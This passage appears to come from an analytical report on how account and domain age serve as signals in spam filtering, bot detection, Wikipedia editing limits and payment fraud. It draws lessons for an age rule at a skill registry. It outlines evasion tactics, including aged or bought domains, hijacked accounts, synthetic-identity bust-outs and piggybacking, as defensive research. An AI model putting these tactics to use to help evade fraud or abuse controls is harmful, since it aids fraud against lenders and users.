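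Kelihos made its first retries between 300 and 600 seconds after the refusal, and the default delay in popular greylisting software is 300 seconds. The game-theory work in the previous section predicts this clustering just past a published limit. When the researchers raised the delay to six hours, Kelihos kept trying and eventually delivered its messages, with a cluster of attempts about a day after the first. Lengthening the wait did not stop software that retried, and the researchers recommend a very short one.

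Greylisting also delayed legitimate mail. At the University of Milan's computer science department, with the delay set to five minutes, only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50. Those messages included some spam, so the team also sent mail from ten large webmail services to a server with a six-hour delay. Two services stopped retrying before the delay ended, AOL after about half an hour. Five of the ten retried from changing IP addresses, which can make a server treat each attempt as new. Greylisting software therefore exempts the large providers, so a spammer with an account at one of them avoids the delay.

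A simple delay can thus keep filtering out careless senders for years after the determined ones have adapted. This is probably because spam earns very little per message, so a spammer may gain more by moving on to new addresses than by retrying the servers that refused. Only some servers use greylisting, so a spammer who ignores it can still reach the rest.

ClawHub's age rule applies to every publisher, so an attacker who ignores it can publish nothing there. Attackers will therefore probably adapt to an age rule faster than spammers adapted to greylisting, though some will always be too impatient to wait.

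Domain age shows a similar pattern. Filters have treated new domains with suspicion for many years, but attackers still use disposable ones in huge numbers. Infoblox, which sells security services based on domain lookups, counts domains that appear in its data for the first time. Its *2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report* counted 100.8 million over a year, of which 25.1% were malicious or suspicious. Its 2026 report, *The Cybercrime Machine*, gives 120 million, with nearly 25% at high or critical risk. The company changed its labels between the two reports, so the shares may not be exactly comparable. In the 2026 data, 44% of the threat-related domains were active for a single day.

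### Domains that sat idle and domains bought old

A spammer can register a domain and leave it unused until filters no longer count it as new. *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a way to find such domains when they come into use. A computer has to look up a domain in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, before it can visit a site or deliver mail there, so the number of lookups shows how busy the domain is.

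The detector sorts domains into dormant ones (the quietest 75%), standard ones (the next 20%) and highly active ones (the top 5%). It flags domains that jump from dormant to highly active within a short time, whereas legitimate new services usually grow gradually. In September 2021 it flagged about 26,000 domains a day, whose traffic grew 11.3 times on average on the day they became active. A domain used in the attack on the software company SolarWinds fits this pattern. The attackers registered it in 2018 and left it quiet for two years before its traffic rose about 165-fold.

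Liu, Li and Xu found that 3.8% of the domains flagged as strategically aged were malicious. They compare this with the 1.27% of newly registered domains reported in Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains* (2019), and conclude that strategically aged domains are more than three times as likely to be malicious as new ones. The two studies counted differently.

| | New domains, 2019 | Quiet domains that suddenly became busy, 2021 |
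|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.27% | 3.8% |
| What counted as malicious | malware, phishing and control of infected machines | the same, plus unwanted software and anything that one security vendor had flagged |
| Malicious, suspicious or not safe for work | over 70% | 24.8% |

The wider definition in 2021 raises the second figure by an unknown amount, so the real ratio may be well below three. New domains look far worse than aged ones on the broadest measure, but that measure is biased against them because Unit 42 counts a domain as suspicious if its site has little content or only a placeholder page, and many new domains have no proper site yet. The 2021 group also includes only domains with a sudden jump in traffic, so the comparison doesn't show that old domains in general are riskier than new ones.

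Most attackers still don't wait long. Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains*, published in 2022, examined domains at their first sign of traffic. Those it flagged as potentially malicious had started carrying traffic an average of 5.57 days after registration. Since a wait can't be negative, that average means at most about 17% of them waited 32 days or longer. The team also found 152 abusive domains that had waited more than a year. Only 37% of the flags had been confirmed, independently or in-house, a month later, so these figures include some innocent domains.

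A check for sudden jumps in traffic is harder to avoid than an age limit. The spammer can raise the volume slowly, as an honest company does when warming up a domain, but then the domain earns little for weeks while recipients may report it. A jump is also far from proof of abuse, since three-quarters of the domains flagged in 2021 fell into none of the bad categories. Liu, Li and Xu added a second test, which looked for bursts of lookups to machine-generated names under the same domain, like those malware uses to send out stolen data. After further filtering, about two domains a day remained, few enough for a person to check, but the test is designed for spying campaigns and would miss most spam.

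Buyers can avoid waiting for a domain to age by choosing an old one. Infoblox (2026) explains that a domain transferred before its registration lapses typically keeps its original creation date. Some registrars openly auction such domains and let customers sort them by age or past traffic. If the registration lapses and someone else registers the name, the creation date resets, but a filter with a record of the name may still treat it better than a brand-new one. In the first half of 2026, such re-registrations made up nearly 20% of all new registrations under generic endings such as .com and .net, or about 50,400 a day.

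Spammers were already using expired names in 2012. Hao and colleagues found that 30% of the spammers' new .com domains had belonged to someone else and then been available for a while. Only 6.8% of these had appeared on a blocklist or in the spam trap in the months before, and they infer that spammers deliberately chose names with a clean past. That inference is weak because, if only about 1% of domains end up in spam, a spammer who picked expired names at random would also get mostly clean ones.

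Whoever registers an expired domain can also receive its existing traffic. In one case Infoblox describes, a marketing service let a domain lapse after a larger company bought the business. Major news sites still had links to the domain built into their pages, and nobody noticed that the links had stopped working. In February 2026 an attacker registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. Most people who acquire old domains are not attackers. Investors buy them to resell, and security researchers buy them to keep them from criminals. Infoblox tried to estimate how many buyers intended to use the domains but could not.

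### Authentication and hijacked accounts

All these checks depend on knowing which domain a message really comes from. Email originally let anyone write any address in the sender line, so a spammer could skip an age check by forging a ten-year-old domain. Three standards now make this harder:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail, and the receiver compares the connecting machine with the list.
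- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that the owner has published.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the address the reader sees. That address must belong to a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, and the owner can ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

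A spammer can pass all three checks by registering a domain and publishing the right records, which takes minutes, so a pass isn't evidence that the sender is honest. The checks are still useful because complaints about a message count against the domain that sent it. A spammer who wants a good reputation then has to build one, or buy or steal a domain that has one.

Spammers can also get past age checks by stealing a single mailbox. If a thief obtains the password to an accountant's email, the thief's messages leave through the accountant's usual server with a valid signature from a domain that is years old. Receivers that have already accepted mail from the server won't greylist it, and the thief has no new address to warm up. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity in Domain Registrars* (2023) describes spammers doing the same with whole domains, by hijacking the owner's account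 at the registrar or breaking into the website.

The remaining clue is again a change in behaviour. If the accountant normally writes to 30 people a day, a message to 3,000 is a strong sign that the account has been stolen, and the mail provider can stop it with a daily limit. This works because spammers need volume to make money. Someone who hijacks the account of a popular skill's publisher needs only one ordinary-looking update, so a registry that watched only for bursts of publishing would miss it.

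## Account age in social bot detection

Social media platforms have a much longer record of each account than a mail server has of an unknown sender. On Twitter, anyone could look up when an account opened, how much it had posted and how many followers it had. For more than a decade, researchers have used these facts to look for social bots, which are accounts that software runs to spread spam, push political messages or make somebody look popular.

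Detectors can treat newer accounts as more suspicious. They can also use account age to calculate average daily rates of posting, gaining followers and following other accounts. An account with 5,000 posts has averaged 1.4 a day if it is ten years old and 500 a day if it is ten days old, and hardly anyone writes 500 posts a day by hand.

### What account history adds to a detector

In June 2026, Katyal compared two kinds of evidence on 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017–18. Human reviewers had labelled 1,045 of them as bots. Twenty-four features described the account's history and profile, including its age, daily rates, follower counts and the shape of its username. Another 12 came from the text of the profile and one sampled post. The main classifier was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on labelled accounts and combines their predictions.

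| Features used | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.830 |
| Account history only | 0.977 |
| Both | 0.981 |

Adding text to account history improved detection very little. Account age was the most important single feature in the combined model. The human accounts averaged 2,420 days old and the bots 1,429 days, or about 6.6 and 3.9 years. But when Katyal removed the five features based on age, the AUC of the history classifier fell only from 0.981 to 0.971 on a held-out test set. Bots also had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts and more often kept the default profile design, so the classifier could still tell most accounts apart without age.

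About 46% of the humans in this collection had Twitter's verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots. At the time, Twitter gave the badge mainly to public figures and organisations, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell famous accounts from obscure ones. That would be much less useful among ordinary users.

Bots also made up 43% of the collection. At the standard cut-off, the history classifier caught 88% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the humans. If only 1% of accounts were bots, the same rates would mean that only about 21% of flagged accounts were bots. Katyal's only other test used 100 unlabelled accounts, so it can't show whether the classifier works elsewhere.

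### A gap of years and a rule of days

The average gap of 2.7 years suggests that an age rule should stop many bots, depending on where it sets the limit. Katyal reports a standard deviation of 513 days for the bots' ages and 748 days for the humans'. If we assume that the ages in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, we can estimate how many accounts each limit would stop.

| Minimum age | Bots below the limit | Humans below the limit |
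|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 years | 26% | 3.8% |
| 4 years | 52% | 10% |

These are approximations, and the one-year row is the least reliable because it depends on the far ends of the curves. On the same assumption, age alone would have a ROC AUC of about 0.86. Age can therefore rank bots and humans fairly well even though a one-year minimum would catch only about one bot in fifty. Stopping half of these bots would require a minimum age of nearly four years, which would also shut out about a tenth of the humans.

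The approximation is useless for a seven-day cutoff because most of the bots counted below that age would have negative ages. The true share of bots under a week old was probably tiny.

Katyal's ages also aren't quite the ages that a rule would check. The study calculated every account's age on 1 January 2018, but a rule applies when an account first tries to do something. A bot that started spamming on its first day and survived for four years is recorded as four years old, although a seven-day rule would have delayed it. Estimating a short rule's effect would require knowing how old each account was at its first abuse. The accounts that Twitter sellers supplied in 2012–13 were a median of 31 days old at delivery, so most of them would have passed a seven-day rule before anyone used them.

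### Which features attackers can change

Katyal argues that detectors should rely on account history because language models now write convincing posts at almost no cost. To test this, Katyal simulated two attacks on a text classifier. The milder one edited bots' posts to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and removed excess capitals and punctuation. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The harsher one replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

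The history classifier stayed at 0.981 in both attacks because they changed only text, which that classifier doesn't use. Katyal assumed that attackers could not alter an account's history, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can. Nobody can edit the creation date, but an operator can let an account age, choose how many accounts to follow, post on a schedule and buy followers. A fairer test would have changed those features too.

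Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, had already studied how Twitter spammers evade detectors. They expanded the work in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013), which scores how robust each feature is. For a feature *F*, the score is

*R*(*F*) = *C*(*F*) − *P*(*F*),

where *C* is what a spammer must spend to evade the feature and *P* is the profit the spammer makes by doing so. Yang and colleagues had no reliable figures for most costs and profits, so they sorted the features into three grades.

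| Feature | Robustness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of followers | Low | Websites sold followers for 0.5 to 5 cents each |
| Posts per day, accounts followed per day | Low | The spammer sets the pace |
| Share of followed accounts that follow back | Medium | Spammers can't make strangers follow them |
| Whether an account's contacts know each other | High | Spammers mostly follow unrelated people |
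| Account age | High | Nobody can change the creation date |

They acknowledged that a spammer could obtain an old account but thought that this would be very expensive. Their example was a bid of $1,550 for an account with more than 1,390 followers. That price was for an account with an audience, but a spammer who only needs age can use any old account. At about the same time, sellers were charging a few cents for accounts almost a year old, so age belonged among the cheap features. Waiting also lowers an account's daily rates, because they are divided by its age in days.

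The ratings for the other features are better supported. Yang and colleagues collected 485,721 accounts, identified 2,060 spammers among them and ran four earlier detectors on a sample. The best of the four caught 78% of the spammers. The spammers that the detectors missed had follower and post counts closer to those of ordinary accounts. A random forest with ten new features, most of them about an account's contacts or its use of automatic posting, caught about 85% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 0.4% of normal accounts.

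They then ran a detector with these features on 3,500 randomly chosen accounts and manually checked the 70 accounts it flagged. They found 37 spammers, 25 suspicious advertisers and eight accounts that had posted nothing malicious. Precision was therefore 53%, or 89% if the advertisers count as correct detections.

### Two results from 2015

Two 2015 studies reached different conclusions about age because they examined different kinds of abuse. For *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015), researchers bought 3,000 fake Twitter followers from three shops for $46. They compared 1,950 of these with 1,950 accounts they had verified as human, through a test or by hand.

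They then calculated each feature's information gain, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether an account is fake. When half the accounts are fake, this uncertainty starts at one bit, so the gain ranges from 0 for a useless feature to 1 for a perfect one.

| Feature | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Share of followed accounts that follow back | 0.905 |
| Number of posts | 0.621 |
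| Account age | 0.539 |
| Accounts followed per day | 0.355 |
| Number of accounts followed | 0.263 |

Age was informative here, though not the best clue. Its information gain doesn't show that the fakes were younger. If a shop had opened thousands of accounts in the same few weeks, their ages would cluster, and a detector could learn that cluster and identify the accounts even if they were several years old. It would have to learn a new cluster whenever the shop restocked.

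Fixed rules did much worse. The social media company Socialbakers had suggested that an account was probably fake if it still had the default profile picture after two months. Cresci and colleagues found that this rule caught about 0.1% of the fake followers, because the shops had given nearly all of them pictures.

El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015), in *Hunting for Spammers*, found that about three quarters of the posts they examined from popular hashtags in Saudi Arabia were spam. Some spammers left their accounts nearly idle for a long time after opening them, which defeated detection by account age and by lifetime posting rate. Others took over accounts whose owners had used them normally for years.

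Suppose a spammer leaves an account idle for 700 days and then posts 50 times a day for two weeks. The account has 700 posts over 714 days, or about one a day, which looks normal. El-Mawass and Alaboodi therefore also calculated the rate over an account's latest 200 posts, which for this account would be 50 a day.

When they selected the most useful features for their own detector, they chose neither account age nor any feature based on follower counts. The spammers they studied had evidently learned to manage both. Age was more useful for detecting the cheap followers that shops sold in bulk, whose makers had less reason to put effort into each account.

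### Bots that imitate people

A more sophisticated bot could copy how people behave over time. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. They wrote each account's activity as a string of letters, with one letter each for posts, replies and shares. Bots that run the same program tend to have long sequences of letters in common, and one detector looks for these shared sequences.

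The researchers used a genetic algorithm to modify the bots' strings. For 20,000 rounds, it randomly altered and recombined the strings, keeping the versions whose shared stretches were most like those of 3,474 real people.

The detector caught 85.8% of ordinary bots but only 21.0% of the evolved ones. A second detector that examined the content of posts caught about 36% of each group. The genetic algorithm had optimised the same measure that the first detector used, so the 21.0% figure applies to an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works. The bots were also only strings of letters and never had to attract followers or sell anything.

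The evolved bots' sequences of actions were more random than those of real people, who tend to favour certain actions. The researchers suggested adding a check for this, though a bot maker could then add the same measure to the program's goals.

This experiment suggests that a patient attacker could fake an account's activity while waiting for it to age, though it did not test account age. Language models should make that easier, because one program can write believable hobby posts for a thousand accounts as they age. Katyal found no public collection of hand-labelled bots known to run on language models and did not use a language model in the attacks, so the figure of 0.977 may be too high for the bots that operators can build now.

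Katyal's detector also performed worst on the quarter of test accounts with the fewest posts, where its AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.996 in the third quarter. A sleeper account that posts little gives a detector less data, and many honest GitHub users are no more active.

### Old accounts under new names

An account's age shows when it was created, but its owner or purpose may be much newer. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* defines misleading repurposing as a substantial change that gives an account a new identity or purpose while hiding its past from the public. In one of its examples, a Turkish account posed as an attractive woman and posted romantic quotations until it had 40,000 followers. Its owner sold it on an underground forum before the 2015 elections. The buyer deleted the old posts and gave the account a name similar to that of Oy ve Ötesi ("Vote and Beyond") in order to attack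 the group.

Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer compared old and new profiles in an archive of Twitter posts. They examined 1.57 million accounts that had at least 5,000 followers and were active in the first half of 2020. Their classifier flagged 106,548 of them, nearly 7%, as repurposed. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended only 20.7% of the flagged accounts.

The 7% is probably an overestimate. Among accounts that had heavily changed both their name and description, the version of the classifier with the highest AUC caught 93% of the repurposed accounts but also flagged 37% of those that had not been repurposed. Many people rename themselves for harmless reasons, and the researchers recommend that an expert check every flagged account.

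About 32% of repurposed accounts had posts deleted when the name changed, compared with 5% of other renamed accounts. Among accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed influence campaigns, repurposing tended to follow a long dormant period, but the researchers did not see this among popular accounts. Dormancy followed by a new name is therefore a useful clue for detecting some attackers, but checking for it would miss others.

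A repurposed account keeps its creation date and its audience. The repurposed YouTube channels that Cuevas and colleagues found through one marketplace had more than 193 million subscribers in total.

Platforms can make it harder to repurpose accounts by restricting or disclosing name changes. Reddit doesn't let users change their names, while Facebook keeps a log of old names and tells followers when a popular account changes its name. A skill registry could show a publisher's previous names beside the account's age, but this wouldn't reveal a sale if the buyer kept the old name.

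Hijacked accounts are harder to detect than fake ones because the thief's activity is mixed with the owner's. In *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers*, Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018) tried to predict likely victims using login records from a company with hundreds of millions of users. From one week of logins, their classifier identified 50.6% of the accounts that the company would flag as suspicious a month later. Its false-positive rate was 0.49%, but only 18.3% of the accounts it picked were later flagged, which implies that the company flagged about one account in 460. A service could reasonably ask everyone on such a list for an extra login code, but not suspend them all.

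### Wikipedia's age and edit thresholds

Wikipedia has long combined a short minimum account age with a minimum number of edits. Anyone can edit most pages on the English-language site, but an account must usually be four days old and have made ten edits before it can change partly protected pages. Wikipedia calls accounts that meet this requirement autoconfirmed. For some contentious subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict, the requirement is 30 days and 500 edits.

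Until 2017, anyone with a registered account could publish a new Wikipedia article immediately. Wikipedia limited this to autoconfirmed accounts in a trial from September 2017 to March 2018, and its editors then made the limit permanent. A newcomer can still write a draft and ask an experienced editor to review it, which gives honest newcomers a way to publish that a strict age rule doesn't offer.

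People game these thresholds with trivial edits, such as adding a space and then removing it. At 30 seconds an edit, ten edits take five minutes and 500 take a little over four hours. An attacker who needed four new accounts a day would spend about 17 hours making the edits for the higher threshold by hand, but a script could make them. Administrators can see the meaningless edits in an account's public history and revoke the higher status, so this tactic is easier to notice than an account that has simply waited.

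Banned users who return under new names show how people behave around such limits. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 such users on Wikipedia, matching each banned account with its replacement. The median user opened the replacement 4 days and 20 hours after the ban. The standard deviation was 255 days, so some users waited much longer.

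| | Banned account | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Median time active | 18 days | 3 days 12 hours |
| Median number of edits | 15 | 6 |

At least half of the replacements made six edits or fewer, so they never reached the ten needed to become autoconfirmed. They could still do harm, because most pages don't require that status. The study covers only the evaders whom moderators caught, so it leaves out those who came back and behaved well enough to go unnoticed. A threshold is least likely to stop these people.

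Niverthi and colleagues built a detector that compares a new account's first three edits with those of a banned account, using the pages both accounts edited, the words they used and the comments they left on their changes. It reached an AUC of 0.853. The test data had about 57 ordinary accounts for every ban evader, so on average about eight of the 57 would score as more suspicious than the evader. Moderators could use these scores to decide whom to check first, but not to ban people automatically.

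Features based on dates and durations had an AUC of 0.499 when used alone, no better than guessing. The researchers chose comparison accounts that had opened within a day of each evader's, so this result can't show whether evaders' accounts are younger than most. It does show that the detector's success came from other evidence.

About 32% of the replacement accounts stayed active longer than the banned accounts they replaced. Their usernames were less like the old ones than those of the less successful replacements. They also swore less than the banned accounts had, while the less successful replacements swore more. But the pages they edited overlapped more with those the banned accounts had edited. A registry could similarly compare a new publisher's skills with those of banned publishers, looking for reused instructions, scripts or download addresses.

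## Account age in payment fraud detection

Banks and online shops also treat new accounts with suspicion. They have money at stake in every decision and soon learn from disputed payments which decisions were wrong. Even so, account age seems to play a modest part in detecting payment fraud, and criminals have found several ways to get old accounts.

### How a payment gets its score

When someone pays online by card, the shop, the company that processes its payments and the issuer (the bank behind the card) may each estimate the risk of fraud. A typical system uses a model trained on past fraud to combine features of the payment, such as the amount, the device and the delivery address, into a score. The company using the system accepts payments with low scores and refuses those with high scores. For scores in between, it asks the shopper for more proof, such as a code sent by text message.

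A fraud-scoring model can use a customer's tenure, the time they have held the account, as an input, or it can compare recent behaviour with the account's past. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that does both. Its features include the customer's tenure and the ratio of the past week's activity to a 180-day baseline.

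A card issuer knows how long it has had a customer, but not how long that customer has had an account at the shop. The shop can share the account's age through EMV 3-D Secure, a messaging standard run by EMVCo, which the large card networks set up. According to EMVCo's *EMV® 3-D Secure Whitepaper V2* (2025), the shop sends the issuer details about the cardholder, the device and the account. If the issuer trusts the data, the payment goes ahead without interruption. Otherwise, the shopper may have to verify their identity.

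The documentation of Axepta BNP Paribas, a payment service, lists the account fields. The field for account age has five possible values:

- no account, because the shopper checked out as a guest
- created during this purchase
- less than 30 days old
- 30 to 60 days old
- more than 60 days old

Adyen, another payment company, uses the same time bands and can also use the account's creation date in its own risk check. Similar bands record how long ago the customer saved the card, changed the password or first used the delivery address. The shop can send exact dates instead. If it sends only the band, the issuer cannot tell an account that is 61 days old from one that is ten years old, so an attacker gains nothing in this field by waiting longer than 61 days.

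The shop reports all these values itself, and all are optional. EMVCo warns that dummy values can lead to more challenges or refusals.

Suppose three people each order a $600 phone from the same shop. One opens an account at checkout, another has been a customer for five years, and the third is a thief who has broken into someone else's five-year-old account and changed the password.

| What the shop reports | New account | Old account | Old account, stolen |
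|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Created in this purchase | More than 60 days | More than 60 days |
| Card saved in the account | In this purchase | More than 60 days ago | More than 60 days ago |
| Last password change | None | None | Less than 30 days ago |
| Delivery address first used | In this purchase | More than 60 days ago | In this purchase |
| Purchases in six months | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each issuer has its own model and also looks at the card's history, so these fields alone don't determine the outcome. The new account would probably lead to a challenge. An honest newcomer can enter the code and buy the phone a minute later, but someone with a stolen card number usually can't enter the code. Ravelin's *Authenticate*, a guide for programmers, lists the other possible responses, which include accepting the shopper immediately and rejecting the attempt. If the issuer confirms the shopper's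 identity, it usually takes over the shop's liability for fraud, although the card network makes the final decision.

The regular customer could probably buy the phone without being asked for a code. The thief is using an account of the same age, and only the new password and the new address give the issuer a reason to ask for one. A thief who already knows the old password doesn't need to change it, which leaves only the new address.

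### How much account age adds

The best test of account age would be to train the same fraud detector with and without it and compare the results. Two popular public fraud datasets are poorly suited to this. One is the Bank Account Fraud dataset of 2022. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) explains that its task is to predict which attempts to open a bank account are fraudulent, and at that point the account has no age.

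The IEEE-CIS dataset covers 590,540 payment transactions, with 432 features and a fraud rate of 3.5%, according to *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026). The supplier hid the exact meaning of most columns, including those that measure gaps in time. Researchers have had to guess which of these, if any, shows the time since a customer's first purchase, so a high weight on one of them would be weak evidence about tenure.

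*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tests a broader group of features by comparing a model's performance with and without them on simulated payments. It measures performance by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. PR-AUC suits rare crimes because, unlike ROC AUC, it depends on the base rate. Removing the features that summarise past behaviour, such as running totals and the number of different people paid, cut PR-AUC by 33%. Removing the hour and day of the week cut it by 16%. Past behaviour helped this model, but the test removed many features together, so it can't show how much account age contributes. The model was also weak, with a PR-AUC of only about 0.05 out of a possible 1.

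*Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) lists the ten features that mattered most to a fraud model, mainly on synthetic data, and account age is not among them. Total deposits came first with 5.6% of the total weight, followed by logins from new devices with 5.1%. Three of the ten were sums over the past 90 or 365 days, with a combined weight of about 11%. A two-week-old account can't have a year of spending, so these sums may give the model some of the same information as account age.

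The card industry's own figures don't show a large role for age either. Visa reported in 2022 that its fraud model detected up to 65% more fraud when shops filled in its priority fields than when they left them empty. These fields include the delivery address, email address, phone number and browser details. Account age is part of the account information, which Visa lists only as optional. The 65% is a best case reported by a company that promotes the system, and it measures the effect of fields other than account age.

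OCBC's system, which is in daily use, looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts receive and pass on stolen money. Of its 280 features, 263 describe transactions. Tenure and the time since the customer opened an account belong to a group of 15, and some features count in more than one group. Analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier fixed rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If those rates held for every alert, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

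These percentages measure precision. Recall in daily use is unknown because the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and analysts can investigate only about 100 of them, so they never see most of the mules with low scores. The bank also replaced a few rules with hundreds of features at once, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from tenure.

### Identities that build credit before a bust-out

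A patient attacker can build a credit history by borrowing and repaying. One common method uses a synthetic identity, which combines real information, such as a valid Social Security number, with invented details, such as a name or date of birth (Federal Reserve, 2019). According to the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020), fraudsters often use the details of children, elderly people or homeless people, who are less likely to check their credit records. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022) notes that the theft of a child's number can go unnoticed until the child is old enough to apply for credit or a job.

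The Federal Reserve describes how the fraud usually unfolds:

1. The fraudster applies for credit under the new identity. Lenders often refuse because it has no credit history.
2. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender approves a small loan or a card with a low limit.
3. The fraudster makes payments on time for a few months or even years. The identity earns a good credit report, and lenders agree to higher limits and more accounts.
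4. The fraudster spends up to every limit and disappears. This is the bust-out. The lender finds no real person to pursue for the money.

Fraudsters can also shorten the wait by piggybacking, which means paying a cardholder with good credit to add the invented person to an account as an authorised user for a short time, so that the invented person benefits from the cardholder's credit history. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) also describes a way to steal more. The fraudster reports the invented person as a victim of identity theft, the lender reverses the charges and reopens the credit line, and the fraudster can spend it again.

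A synthetic identity takes more money and work to maintain than an idle GitHub account, because the fraudster has to borrow, repay and keep track of bills for each one. But the fraudster can also steal more by waiting, because the lender keeps raising the credit limit. A skill publisher who behaves well for a year and gains users also has more users to exploit at the end, and doesn't have to repay a loan every month.

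Estimates of losses from synthetic identity fraud are large but rough. Federal Reserve Financial Services (2019) estimates that lenders lost $6 billion in 2016, and the Boston Fed gives a figure of $20 billion for 2020. These two figures don't show that losses more than tripled in four years. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cautions that the industry defines and detects this fraud inconsistently, and calls its own figures estimates of the possible scale.

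Detection rates are just as uncertain. Rippleshot's *Fed White Paper Details Rise of Synthetic Identity Fraud*, a blog post by a company that sells fraud detection, repeats the Federal Reserve's figure that traditional fraud models did not flag 85 to 95% of applicants identified as potential synthetic identities. But a machine-learning tool at one credit union flagged about 85% of such applications in early tests, according to a Federal Reserve paper quoted in National Mortgage News' *How Fed aims to help lenders spot synthetic identity fraud*. The quoted passage gives no false-positive rate, so the tool's precision is unknown. Both figures are for applications, when the identity has the least history. Once an account is open, a synthetic identity can behave like a legitimate customer, according to the Federal Reserve's papers.

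Synthetic identities have become easier to make. Timoney, a Federal Reserve fraud expert, told Payments Dive in 2025 that generative AI helps criminals comb through stolen data, produce varied identities and learn which ones lenders accept. More than 400 American institutions answered Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Financial Institution Risk Officer Survey* (2026) in late 2025, and they reported broad increases in fraud attempts and losses. The survey covers many kinds of payment fraud, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from synthetic identities.

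### Old bank accounts that move stolen money

Money mules are a closer comparison to the trade in aged GitHub accounts, because criminals often use an account that a real customer opened. Some mules knowingly rent out their accounts, while others think they are doing a job or helping a romantic partner. In Britain, people lost more than £450 million in 2024 to scams that persuaded them to send money, and fraudsters often have such payments sent to a mule's account.

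Westmore and Owen (2025) examined data from Lloyds Bank in *Following the Fraud*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute. About 60% of the known mule accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. A one-year minimum age would have stopped about 40% of them and a five-year minimum about 80%, but either would also have shut out every honest customer whose account was newer than the limit.

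Westmore and Owen conclude that criminals appear to prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks. The mule accounts' ages alone don't prove this, because the paper gives no ages for ordinary accounts at the same bank. If most honest customers have held accounts there for more than five years, the mule accounts are younger than average, and age would still be a useful clue. The figures also come from a single bank, which funded the research, and include only the mules it had caught.

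The researchers followed £7.2 million as it left mule accounts between 17 June and 11 August 2024. Nearly 28% of the money the accounts had received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within an hour. After a day, less than 15% remained. A bank that held suspicious incoming payments for 24 hours would keep most of this money recoverable, but it would also delay legitimate payments that looked similar.

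Checking identity when an account opens does little if the customer later hands the account to someone else. Incognia's *The State of Mule Account Handovers in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of more than 500 fraud and compliance specialists in the United States and Europe. 81% said such handovers had increased over the past year, and 83% said they detected them only reactively, for instance after suspicious behaviour or once money was moving. Incognia sells fraud detection, and the survey measures respondents' impressions rather than actual cases, but the answers fit the evidence from sales of social media accounts.

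### Why banks can live with a weak signal

Banks can tolerate these gaps partly because they control how much a wrong judgement costs. If a customer has probability *p* of defrauding the bank and a credit limit *L*, the most the bank expects to lose is

expected loss = *pL*.

Suppose 2% of new customers and 0.1% of established ones commit fraud. With a credit limit of $300 for new customers and $6,000 for established ones, the expected loss is $6 per customer in both groups. Interest and fees from honest customers can cover that, so the bank doesn't need to know which customers are dishonest. If fraudsters who wait until their accounts are established raise that group's rate to 0.5%, its expected loss becomes $30 per customer, and the bank can lower its limits or check sudden spending more closely.

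A skill registry has no equivalent of a $300 limit. A skill from a week-old account can run with the same access as one from a ten-year-old account, and on many machines this includes every saved password and key. The registry could cap how many people may install a newcomer's skill, but this would limit only the number of victims, not how much each victim could lose in a single installation.

Banks can also stop or undo many payments. They can hold a transfer while they check it, and a cardholder who disputes a charge may get the money back through a chargeback. These measures aren't always fast enough, as the mule accounts show, and fraudsters exploit them by falsely claiming identity theft. A registry can delete a malicious skill, and its users can replace their passwords. But nobody can recall a copied customer database, and banks usually can't reverse the transfer when a thief empties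 a cryptocurrency wallet.

A bank also learns from disputes which payments were fraudulent. When a customer reports an unfamiliar charge, the bank gains a labelled example for training its next model. OCBC gets its labels from police orders to seize money and from its analysts' decisions, and it adds newly confirmed cases to its training data. A bank can therefore find out when criminals have begun to use older accounts and reduce the weight of age in its model.

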